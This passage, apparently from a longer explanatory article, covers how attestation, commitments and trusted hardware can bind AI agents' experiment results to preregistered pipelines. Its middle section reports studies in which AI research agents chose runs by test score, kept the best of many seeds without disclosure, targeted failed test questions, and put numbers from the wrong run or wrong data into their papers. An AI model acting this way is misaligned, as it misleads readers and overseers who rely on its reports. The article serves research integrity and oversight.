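# Remote attestation and verifiable compute for enforcing committed experiment pipelines

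## What has to be proved, and what remote attestation can show

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. It belongs to verifiable compute, a wider family of methods for checking a computation without trusting whoever ran it. Both come from computer security, where a hospital's server, for instance, may refuse to send patient records to a machine that cannot show it is in a known good state. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to scientific experiments. A scientist can preregister a study by publishing its plan before seeing any results, but Keita and Homan (2026) observe in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that this fixes the plan without binding the execution to it. Readers have only the scientist's word that the study followed the plan. An AI agent that runs its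 own experiments widens this gap because it can try many analyses quickly and with little effort.

### One experiment, four claims

Suppose an agent wants to test whether a change to a training procedure makes a classifier more accurate. Before starting, it publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the training script, the dataset, and the script for the statistical test that will compare the new classifier with the old one. Two days later it releases all three files and reports an improvement with p = 0.03. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the change has no effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant if it is below 0.05.) Anyone can confirm that the released files match the fingerprints, which shows that the agent did not swap the files afterwards, but not that it ran them.

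"Only the committed code ran on the committed data" sounds like one statement, but it contains four:

1. This code ran.
2. It ran on this data.
3. It produced this result.
4. Nothing else ran on the data.

If the script is deterministic and needs little compute, and the data are public, a sceptical reader can settle the first three claims by rerunning it, though no rerun can settle the fourth. Often these conditions don't hold. Training may cost more than any reviewer can spend, or the data may be medical records. Even an honest rerun may give a different output, because parallel hardware adds floating-point numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) raises this difficulty. Trusted hardware is attractive in these cases.

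Yet the meaning of p = 0.03 depends on it. Suppose the change to the training procedure has no effect, and the agent tries 20 analyses, varying the random seed, the subset of the data or the outcome measure. Each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the chance of at least one result as good as p = 0.03 is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Analyses of a single dataset usually overlap, which lowers these figures, but they stay well above 5% unless the analyses are nearly identical. A reader who sees only one of the 20 p-values cannot correct for the other 19.

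Honest researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Reading Between the Citations* (2026), three runs of one evaluation gave p-values of 0.070, 0.022 and 0.180 on a single measure. The main text reports the second run, the only one below 0.05. The paper justifies this choice for reasons other than the p-value and lists all three values in an appendix, so readers can judge. Without the appendix, every statement about the published run would still have been true.

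### Hashes, commitments, signatures and trusted hardware

The fingerprints in the example are hashes. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string, in this case 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore creates a commitment, which fixes the file's contents without revealing them.

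A cryptographic commitment should prevent the committer from changing the content later and outsiders from learning it early. A bare hash works well for the first purpose, but it hides only content that outsiders could not guess. If the file holds one of ten plausible settings, a rival can hash all ten and look for the match, so careful committers add a long random string before hashing and release it with the file. A commitment also needs a date from someone other than the committer, because it is useless if the agent hashed its plan after seeing the results.

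A signer uses a private key to produce a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. Certificates can form a chain, in which each key signs the certificate for the next key, starting from a root key that the person checking already trusts.

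None of these records can show what a machine ran. The agent's software could hash a script it never executed and sign any number. Sokolov says of such records that "the witness is also the suspect". Stronger evidence has to come from something beneath the software that the operator (whoever controls the machine) can rewrite.

Chip makers offer trusted execution environments, or TEEs, which are parts of a processor that isolate a program from the machine's owner and operating system. In the usual design, described in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects one program, while a confidential virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Confidential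 virtual machines suit machine learning better because the usual libraries run with little change.

A remote reader also needs to know what is inside the isolated environment, so the hardware takes a measurement, a hash of the software loaded into the TEE. On Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, the measurement covers the virtual machine's initial memory contents and the initial state of its processors. Anything that happens later needs further measurements, which are commonly chained. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it, and the hardware folds the new hash h into a register, replacing the old value r with H(r ‖ h), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to such a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and the order in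 which they were loaded.

### The attestation protocol, step by step

The terms used below come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an informational document rather than a standard, published by the internet's technical standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force. It describes an architecture for remote attestation that fits any make of processor and has three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to make a decision. In the running example, the attester is the confidential virtual machine on which the agent trains its classifier. The relying party might be a journal or the laboratory that employs the agent, and the verifier can be any party with the right software and keys.

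The following details of the exchange on Intel TDX come from Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* and *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026).

1. **Measurement.** When the host creates the virtual machine, a trusted Intel component called the TDX module hashes its contents. The host's own operating system has no say in the value.
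2. **Nonce.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. **Report.** Software inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the processor and asks for a report. The processor returns the measurements together with the nonce, and adds an authentication code that it computes with an internal secret.
4. **Signature.** A small Intel enclave on the same host checks the code, which confirms that the report came from this machine, and signs the report. Intel calls the signed version a quote.
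5. **Certificate chain.** The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates up to Intel's root key. It also checks that the processor's firmware is recent enough. AMD's chain has the same form: a root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a key unique to the chip.
6. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects and the nonce with the one it sent, then passes its verdict to the relying party.

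For a committed experiment, the expected value in the last step must follow from the commitment. The agent in the example published only the hash of a training script, which is not enough. The measurement covers a whole software image, including firmware, kernel and libraries, so it will never equal the hash of one file inside it. The agent must commit to the entire image, or to source code and a build recipe from which anyone can produce the identical image and compute the measurement.

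The nonce stops the agent from sending an old quote. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a returned nonce shows the attester signed the evidence after the verifier chose the nonce. But the values in the evidence may be much older, as when a machine stores its measurements at start-up and signs them a week later.

Everything above the root key depends on the manufacturer, which installs the signing key and vouches for the chip. Anyone who extracts such a key can forge attestations. The choice of verifier also matters. Google Cloud runs a verification service for its own confidential machines, so a customer who uses it relies on the hardware's operator to judge evidence about that hardware. The customer can avoid this by fetching the raw report with open-source tools. According to Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime*, anyone can also check Intel's quotes from anywhere.

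### Tying the data and the result to the report

So far the protocol supports only the first claim, not the second or third. A measurement of the image doesn't identify a dataset that arrives over the network or the number the program finally produces. Software inside the TEE can link these to the report through a small field whose contents it chooses. On Intel TDX this field holds 64 bytes, which is room for two SHA-256 hashes, and one is enough. The committed program can hash the dataset and the results file, join both hashes to the nonce, and put a single hash of all three in the field. The report's signature then covers the dataset, the results and the nonce. If the agent later changes 0.30 to 0.03 in the results file, the hash no longer matches.

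*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this pattern to language models. One signed statement fixes the model's weights, another fixes each private input before the computation, and a third ties the model, inputs and system prompt to the output. Sokolov tested the pattern in a small experiment with a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, the security chip found in most PCs. A valid quote with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov altered the register that stood for the model, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched. An old quote failed against a new nonce, and a forged outcome failed against a real quote. The four cases confirm that the protocol's logic is coherent, but they give no evidence about real hardware, because the chip was emulated and a placeholder replaced the model's hash.

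Settings need to be bound as well as files, because a learning rate or random seed given on the command line changes the experiment without changing the hash of the container image (the packaged program and its dependencies). Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists what one commercial service records: the image hash, the full command line, the environment variables passed to the program, up to six nonces, and whether the system restarts the program when it stops. If a verifier checks the image hash but ignores the command line, the agent can try many seeds and report the best result. Most training runs on graphics processors, which need separate evidence. Google's service provides this only for Nvidia's H100, used singly, and its claim that the GPU is in confidential mode covers only the driver, not the entire device.

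A measurement shows only which software the machine loaded, and a program's behavior can change after loading. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning libraries contain flaws that let an attacker replace a model's weights after measurement or divert the program along another path, without changing the attestation. This matters especially for committed experiments, because the agent supplies the data as well as the code. A data file built to exploit a bug in the loading library could take control of the committed program.

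As a remedy, these researchers propose EVOLVE, a system that produces evidence that the named operation ran and that nothing else changed its output. This evidence is called a proof of execution. EVOLVE rewrites the program during compilation so that almost every write to memory, and every jump whose target is not known in advance, passes through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor keeps a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 at the first violation, and it binds the flag to the hashes of the input and output in the hardware-signed report. In tests on trained models, answering requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. These figures may not hold for a long training run, which writes to memory far more. Without such a monitor, the claim that the committed code produced the result depends on the code having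 no exploitable flaw.

### What a container signature covers

Publishers commonly sign their containers, and Sigstore is a free, widely used service for doing this. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a signature guarantees only that someone who had logged in under a given identity made it at a given time, not that the software is any good. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* describes the check, which compares the image's hash with the one in the signature and confirms the signer's identity or key. The result does not depend on whether the image has ever been run. Keita and Homan likewise point out that neither Sigstore nor in-toto, a system that signs each step of a software build, ties a number such as an accuracy score to the computation that produced it.

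Signatures still show who published the image the agent committed to, but a reader needs evidence from the machine to know what ran. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) makes this distinction about its own records, noting that a pinned version shows what the researchers requested and that only a capture from the live machine shows what it loaded.

### Runs that leave no attestation

Suppose the agent's quote is genuine, the measurement matches the committed image, and the signed field contains the hashes of the committed data and of a results file with p = 0.03. The first three claims then hold. But the agent could still have run the committed pipeline faithfully on 20 identical virtual machines and thrown away 19 quotes. The 20 results would differ if rounding varied between runs or if the pipeline drew a new seed each time. The agent need not even have requested the other 19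 quotes, since a quote is produced only when something triggers it. If the agent had a readable copy of the data, it could also have explored the data on an ordinary computer without a TEE.

The obstacle is logical, so better chips will not remove it. Let R be the set of all runs that touched the data and L the set of runs in the published record. The record is complete if every run in R is also in L. An attestation of a run r proves that r is in R, but no number of such attestations proves that R contains no other runs.

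Evidence for completeness therefore has to come from controlling something every run needs, most obviously the data. If a custodian holds the only readable copy and releases the decryption key only to software whose attestation matches the commitment, then only programs on the custodian's list of releases can have read the data. This assurance depends on there being no other readable copy. Keita and Homan, who want conferences to require signed records of experiments, concede that such records don't cover runs outside the recording software, and that preregistration only partly closes this gap.

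Some researchers voluntarily keep a full record. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), an experiment on how language models turn written theories into programs, went through four rounds of sealing its analysis with independent timestamps. The team reports that it abandoned the first three before reading any result, and sealed a dated record of each failure before beginning the next round. The timestamps prove that the three abandoned attempts existed, but readers have to trust that there was no fifth. The team also admits that experience from the early rounds may have shaped the design of the last, and no seal on the final plan could show that influence.

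### Genuine data and sound code

Even when the record is complete, attestation cannot show two more things. The first is where the data came from. A hash can show that a file has not changed since it was committed, but not what happened to it before then. An agent could invent a dataset in which the new training procedure wins, commit to it, and run an honest test on it inside a TEE, and every check would pass. It could also delete unfavorable rows from real data before hashing. *Position* (2026), which proposes that peer reviewers check the logs of machine-learning experiments, likewise acknowledges that this check does not fully prevent dataset manipulation or cheating in which a program uses test-example identifiers to look up the right answers. Evidence of origin has to come from outside the computation, for instance from a laboratory instrument or a data provider that signs the file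 before the agent receives it.

The second is whether the code is a sound test of the hypothesis. Attestation establishes "code identity, not benignity", in the words of *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing the intermediary services that relay requests to language models. The paper is concerned with malicious code, but the distinction applies equally to bad statistics. A common error in machine learning is leakage, in which information from the test examples gets into training and inflates the score. Keita and Homan cite a survey that found leakage in 294 published papers across 17 fields. If the committed script has this flaw, the hardware will correctly certify that the flawed script ran on the committed data and produced the inflated number. Someone still has to read the script to find the flaw, but the commitment and the attestation show that the script they are reading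 is the one that ran.

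## How AI research agents have picked among their own runs

Researchers have caught real agents doing much the same as the hypothetical agent that runs 20 analyses and publishes one. An agent can report a genuine result that it chose because it looked good, and only a count of all the runs would reveal the choice. It can also attach a number to the wrong run or the wrong data, and a signed report that binds the number to its run is usually enough to reveal the error. Most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks whose organizers kept the agents' files or logs, which ordinary readers of a paper can't see.

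### Choosing by test score

Machine-learning researchers usually fit models on a training set, compare them on a validation set, and measure the winner once on a test set. If they compare models on the test set instead, the winner's score is partly luck, and they have no unused data left to measure how much.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined whether two open-source systems follow this rule. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both take a research task and carry it through experiments to a finished paper. Each has a reward function that rates competing experiments and picks the one to develop further or report. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of colored shapes by a hidden logical rule, so that the underlying language models could not have memorized it.

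The researchers collected 20 research projects and took five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. In a second version of each set, they reversed the test scores and left the others unchanged, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. Each reward function chose ten times per project in each version, giving 200 choices per condition. A function that ignored test scores would have made similar choices in both versions.

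| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both functions favored candidates with better test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 did so about half the time even when everything else counted against the candidate. The reversed sets are artificial, since a model that does badly in validation rarely excels on the test. The experiment also doesn't measure how much this selection inflates the scores in finished papers, and both systems date from 2025. It does show that the component that decides what to report had access to the test results and used them.

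Binding the reported score to its run would not have exposed this, since a reader would also need to know how many candidates the system had measured on the test set. If the agent commits only to the winning script, its other candidates stay hidden. Committing to the whole search program, including the rule for picking a winner, lets anyone read in the code that the rule uses test scores, but someone still has to establish that the search ran only once.

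Luo and colleagues tested whether a detector built from a language model could identify faulty projects. They gave it projects with and without known faults, 200 for each of four kinds of fault. Working from the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selection by test score, it caught 32% of the faulty projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, while wrongly flagging about a quarter of the sound ones in both settings. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require logs and code, but they acknowledge that their techniques may miss misuse that never appears in the logs. If a system trimmed its own logs, a reviewer would again do no better than chance.

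### The best of many near-identical runs

InnovationEval, an evaluation Owen published at the research institute Epoch AI in October 2026, comes closest to the 20-analyses example. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), agents launched many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection that fell outside the task's scope was removed.

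Picking the best result separately for each dataset inflates reported accuracy more than picking the single best run. Suppose 20 runs differ only in their random seed, and accuracy on each of four datasets varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, independently across datasets. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that picks the best run for each dataset raises its reported average accuracy by about 0.9 points without improving its method. Picking the single run with the best average raises it by about half as much, because averaging over four datasets halves the standard deviation.

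In this case, signed reports would show that the four numbers came from different runs, which a reader might not have guessed from a table with one row per method. A reader would still not know from the reports that there were 20 runs to choose from.

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, found the same practice in a different setting. They searched execution logs, which the software running the agent writes step by step, for actions that broke a rule of the task or of good practice. One rule forbids picking a seed by its score. The logs included 91 runs of PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The two GPT models in the study broke rules only four times in total. In three of those cases, the agent reran one recipe with other seeds and kept the best score. These are direct observations, though three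 cases are too few to estimate a rate. Detecting the practice requires knowing how many runs the agent made.

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 broke rules more often and in a different way. In 22 of their 24 cases of rule-breaking, the agent looked up which test questions the model had failed, wrote training examples to cover them, and tested again. The order of events matters more here than the number of runs. Committing to the training data before the first test would have ruled this out, whereas a hash published afterwards would be valid even for a contaminated file.

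The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that PostTrainBench's own auditors had ruled to be cheating. The log of the eleventh run did not include the script that prepared its training data, so even a record that the agent does not write itself can be incomplete.

### Noise that agents read as progress

Selecting among runs produces impressive numbers only if results vary by chance. They varied widely in at least one benchmark that Shi and colleagues studied, the nanoGPT speedrun, which is a contest to train a small language model faster. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most changes to the configuration did.

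The researchers compared what agents concluded from their experiments with the logged results, for 310 speedrun experiments and 150 from Chip-Bench, a chip design benchmark. They counted an improvement as real if it beat the best result so far in the same run. Of the results that agents read as improvements, 16% were real in the speedrun experiments and 29% on Chip-Bench. The speedrun verdicts were still somewhat informative, since only 1% of the results that agents dismissed were real improvements. The Chip-Bench verdicts were almost uninformative, since 31% of the experiments on which the agent gave no verdict were improvements, close to the 29% for results that agents read as improvements.

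Agents then built on these mistakes. On the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments extended a gain that was not real. An agent that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring variant and starts again from there is selecting on luck at every step, even if it never means to pick a flattering result. These verdicts come from working logs rather than finished papers, so they are weak evidence of how often agents publish false improvements.

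Binding would confirm that the supposedly better configuration reached its score once. A reader also needs the results of the other runs, not just their number, to judge whether the gain exceeds the variation between seeds.

### Numbers from the wrong run or the wrong data

In October 2026, the benchmark Into the Unknown gave nine agents 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences and asked for a follow-up to each. The language model GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times. It first checked their integrity, for example whether the reported values matched the recorded outputs. Only 21 submissions passed this check, and none passed the two later checks for completeness and scientific merit. The pass rate depends on the grader. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, though both ranked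 the three groups of vendors in the same order.

Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. Checks that the code matched the paper failed 52% of the time, and checks that the numbers were traceable failed 38% of the time. One paper described 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when nine had run. Binding would catch both, because the agent could not produce a signed record of the missing work. It would not catch an agent that runs thirty seeds and reports ten, because that agent has a signed record of every run it reports.

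The official judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks. This is weak evidence that selective reporting was rare, because the judge worked from the directory the agent left behind. If the agent had overwritten or deleted a run's output, the judge might have missed it.

To learn what was wrong with the numbers, the researchers labeled 256 of them by hand, from 18 submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the result that the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 did not appear at all. After correcting for the way they had drawn the sample, they put the share of unsupported numbers that came from the wrong experiment, metric or run at 81%, or about four in five. Some of their examples:

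| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline run |
| Mean error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error instead of the relative one |
| Error of 0.144 for a control condition | The error in a different condition |
| An overhead of 1.57 times for a quantum circuit | A timing line of 1.57 seconds |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattributing a real number, not inventing one, but their own figures give a reason for caution. They slightly changed the last digits of reported numbers and searched the agents' files for the resulting wrong values. Some 88% of these turned up, because the files hold so many numbers. An invented number would therefore often match something in the files by accident, and the timing line in the table may be such a match. The baseline's fidelity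 printed under the proposed method's name looks like a real mix-up, but finding a number in the files doesn't by itself show whether it was misattributed or invented.

For the same reason, checking that a reported value exists somewhere in the output is nearly useless. This check accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers built a stricter check, which compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, and accepts a match only if that match is better than those for ten slightly altered values. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable.

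A signed record would replace this guesswork if it named the experiment, metric and seed along with the value. Hashing an unlabeled results file would not be enough, because the agent could still copy the wrong line from it. The researchers recommend having the program insert values into the paper from labeled result files, so that the agent never retypes them. This is simpler than signing and works well with it. Agents already differ widely in how traceable their numbers are. Across 99 submissions, the strict checker certified an average of 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, and averages of 8% to 17% for the other seven agents.

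Swapped data is even easier to expose. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Neither system did this, but The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs because it had generated its own dataset or used only part of the one supplied, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither. Detecting this doesn't require counting runs, because the hash of the data in the signed report would differ from the committed hash and the check would fail.

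### Case studies that found no concealment

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report more honest conduct. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review the results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. The team read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling.

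If anything, the agents tended to abandon the attractive claims they began with when the experiments failed. In one project, the agent tested a rival method with an equal training budget and reported the result, even though it overturned the paper's main claim. The agent also supplied a single script to reproduce every result.

The evidence is thin, because there were only five runs, including two pilots, and the agents knew that reviewers would grade them. The expert reviewers rejected both papers, and one wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agents had dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests and then presented the negative results as substantial findings. Some members of the team thought that settling so early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, the exploitation of a scoring rule. A negative result can also mislead readers who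 don't know how weak the abandoned tests were. A record of every experiment would give them that information, but binding the final numbers to their runs would not.

These findings seem to clash with Into the Unknown, where all 15 submissions from Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check. The agents worked in different software and on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different criteria. Kirgis and colleagues searched for concealment, while the benchmark's judge failed a paper for any serious mismatch with the files, including careless ones such as printing the baseline's score in the wrong row.

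Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can also select among whole papers by generating many cheaply, submitting them all to peer review and announcing only the acceptances. Even if each accepted paper came with a flawless record of its own experiments, a reader would still need to know how many papers were submitted.

### Choices that leave no trace in the result

People who experiment on AI agents have the same freedom to select. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, deals with studies that use language models as participants, for instance to see whether they share human biases. The paper catalogs choices that researchers can make after seeing results and then leave out of the write-up:

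- which models and versions to test, and which of them to report;
- the exact wording of the prompt, and how many drafts came before it;
- the temperature (how random the model's answers are), other sampling settings and the seed;
- the budget of tokens, turns and tool calls, and how often to retry;
- how to extract an answer from the model's text, what to do with refusals, and which responses to exclude;
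- the outcome measure and the statistical test, and, if another model grades the answers, which model and with what instructions;
- whether to stop or redesign the experiment once results come in.

Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number the person has just seen. The simulation was run in 2,430 versions, which differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have published evidence of human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could even have picked three models that agreed.

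A signed record of the published version could list every setting and still omit the other 2,429 versions. Vaccaro asks researchers to declare in their preregistration how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but concedes that dishonest researchers can lie. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because the cost of recruiting human participants used to limit how many versions anyone could try.

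Controlling access to the data is also a weaker remedy in such studies, because the data are a model's answers, and anyone with a copy of the model can produce more. The provider could count the requests only if the model ran solely on its own servers.

Agents also make some of these choices, often for no evident reason. Luo and colleagues gave their two systems two equally valid accuracy measures. Agent Laboratory reported one measure alone in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, but reported both in 17 of the 20 runs where it was listed second. The order seemed to matter more than which score looked better. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of 40 runs. A committed analysis script would expose this substitution, because the published measure would not match the one in the script.

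Bias in the choice of benchmark is harder to detect. The researchers asked The AI Scientist v2 to choose four of 20 datasets, which were graded into five tiers of difficulty. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest tier, compared with 18% when it could not. It chose the datasets while planning, before any experiment had run, so a commitment would have fixed the easy datasets. Every attestation would then have matched, and a count of runs would have shown no missing runs. To see the bias, a reader would need the list of datasets that the system passed over.

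## A preregistered study analysed once inside an enclave (PeQES)

PeQES (Meißner, Engelmann et al., 2021), an online survey platform from Ulm University in Germany, uses an Intel SGX enclave to limit researchers to one analysis of a dataset, so they have no other results to choose from. The platform is designed mainly for psychology, where a researcher may invent a hypothesis after seeing the data, drop inconvenient respondents as outliers, or test subgroups until one gives a significant result. Preregistration alone cannot prevent these practices, so PeQES never gives researchers the data.

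### From registration to result

The protocol involves a researcher, an ethics board, the participants and the operator of the server.

1. The researcher uploads the survey and the analysis script with a signature. The enclave checks the signature and generates a key pair for this study, keeping the private key to itself.
2. The ethics board attests the enclave to confirm that the hardware is genuine and the PeQES software unmodified. It also sends a nonce, which the enclave signs with the study's private key to show that it holds that key. If the board approves the design, it signs the design together with the study's public key, and the researcher publishes the design as a preregistration.
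3. A participant opens the survey in a browser, which checks the board's signature, agrees on a temporary key with the enclave and encrypts the answers. The enclave signs its part of this exchange with the study key, so participants need not attest the enclave themselves.
4. The enclave decrypts the answers, encrypts them again under a key derived from the study's private key, and gives them to the operator to store.
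5. When the researcher closes the study, the enclave stops accepting answers, runs the script once and returns only its output. It can also sign the output and, if the board requires it, delete the answers.

The measurement that the board checks covers the PeQES software but not the analysis script, which the enclave receives as data. The board's signature ties the script to a key that only the enclave holds. If the enclave then signs the output with the same key, a reader can connect the result to the approved script. But the reader has to trust the board, because nobody else checked the attestation. The enclave's signature covers only the output, so the reader can't tell from it how many people answered unless the script reports the number.

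### Why nobody else can analyze the answers

In PeQES, the researcher should never have a readable copy of the data. If only the enclave can decrypt the answers, every analysis must happen inside it, and its software permits only one. This comes close to proving that no other analysis was run on the data. The researcher can choose when to close the study but cannot see interim results, so they cannot stop collecting data because the results look good.

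One run of a script can still contain many tests. The sample script in the paper compares two age groups on five personality traits. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. But the script is public, so readers can see all five tests and correct for them.

The operator supplies the web page that encrypts participants' answers in their browsers, so an altered page could send the researcher a readable copy. Meißner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and assume that the operator would not risk getting caught. They suggest a browser extension that checks the page against a transparency log. In Meta's system for collecting statistics from phones, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), each device compares the hash of the enclave's software with the published one before it sends anything. That requires software on the device, which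 PeQES avoids so that anyone with a browser can take part.

A researcher could also register the same design several times, recruit new participants each time and publish the best result. The board must sign every registration, so its files would show the repeats, but readers of the paper would not see them. The cost of recruiting people discourages this, but the cost is too low to be a deterrent if language models take the survey, as in the experiments Vaccaro discusses.

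### What "once" demands of the enclave

An enclave can block a second run of a script only if it has a record of the first, and the operator controls the enclave's power supply and disk. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes two attacks that exploit this control. In a rollback, the operator stops the enclave and restarts it from an older saved state. In cloning, the operator starts two copies from the same state and feeds them different inputs.

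SGX lets an enclave save its state by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that depends on the processor and, in the strictest mode, on the exact software in the enclave. The same software on the same chip can later decrypt the saved state and detect any tampering, but it cannot determine whether that state is the latest version.

Running a deterministic script again on the same answers would only repeat the output, so an attacker has to vary the answers. An operator and a researcher working together could save the state after 100 responses, close the study and get p = 0.20, then restore the saved state, collect 50 more responses and run the analysis again. Repeated runs can also expose individuals. If 100 responses average 3.00 and the same 100 plus one more average 3.02, the last person answered 5. Meißner and colleagues give this kind of reconstruction as one reason for running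 the script only once.

PeQES uses a Merkle tree to protect against rollback. The enclave hashes each encrypted response, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. If the operator alters a response, removes it or restores an older version, the recomputed root no longer matches. The enclave needs to keep only the root, and checking one response out of 10,000 takes about 14 steps up the tree. This is enough to protect the stored responses as long as the enclave keeps running.

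Whether it still works after a restart depends on where the enclave keeps the root and the study's private key. The paper describes neither a restart procedure nor a counter. If the root and key exist only in the enclave's memory, a restart destroys them. Rollback would then fail, but a power cut would also end the study, because nobody could ever read the stored answers again. Cloning would fail too, because a second copy of the enclave would generate its own study key, which the board has not signed and which cannot decrypt answers meant for the first copy.

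If the enclave instead seals the root and the key to disk, the study survives a power cut but loses its protection. The operator can keep an old sealed file and the responses stored at that time, then later give both back to the enclave, where the root will match because it is as old as the responses. A second copy of the enclave on the same machine could also open the sealed file and continue the study under the approved key.

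Deletion has the same weakness. The enclave cannot force the operator to erase every copy of the encrypted answers. It can destroy the study key, but this makes the answers unreadable only if no sealed copy of the key survives.

Developers often guard against rollback with a monotonic counter, a number kept in hardware that can only increase. The enclave saves the counter's value with its state and rejects any state whose value is out of date. This is harder to do on Linux, where PeQES ran. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, the company dropped its SGX counters on all Linux platforms starting with version 2.9 of its development kit, and some cloud providers use a separate security chip instead.

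A counter does not reliably stop cloning either. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications, not including PeQES, and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 already used counters against rollback. One of these, BI-SGX, resembles PeQES in that data owners send encrypted records to an enclave, which seals them for storage and later runs researchers' computations on them. In a repaired version of BI-SGX, the enclave raises a counter for each new record and uses the value as the record's index. Briongos and colleagues showed that an operator could start two copies of this enclave and give each a different record. The operator pauses the first copy after it raises the counter and resumes it once the second has raised the counter too. Both copies then read the same value and seal different records under one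 index. The operator can later choose which record a researcher's query will use.

### Run limits that survive a restart

ElephantDP, a system described in *Elephants Do Not Forget* (Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024), shows what PeQES would need. It answers statistical queries with random noise added to protect individuals, and stops when a preset privacy budget runs out. The team first attacked a simpler system by killing the enclave's process whenever the budget ran out, restoring the original budget file, and repeating the same query until the noise averaged away.

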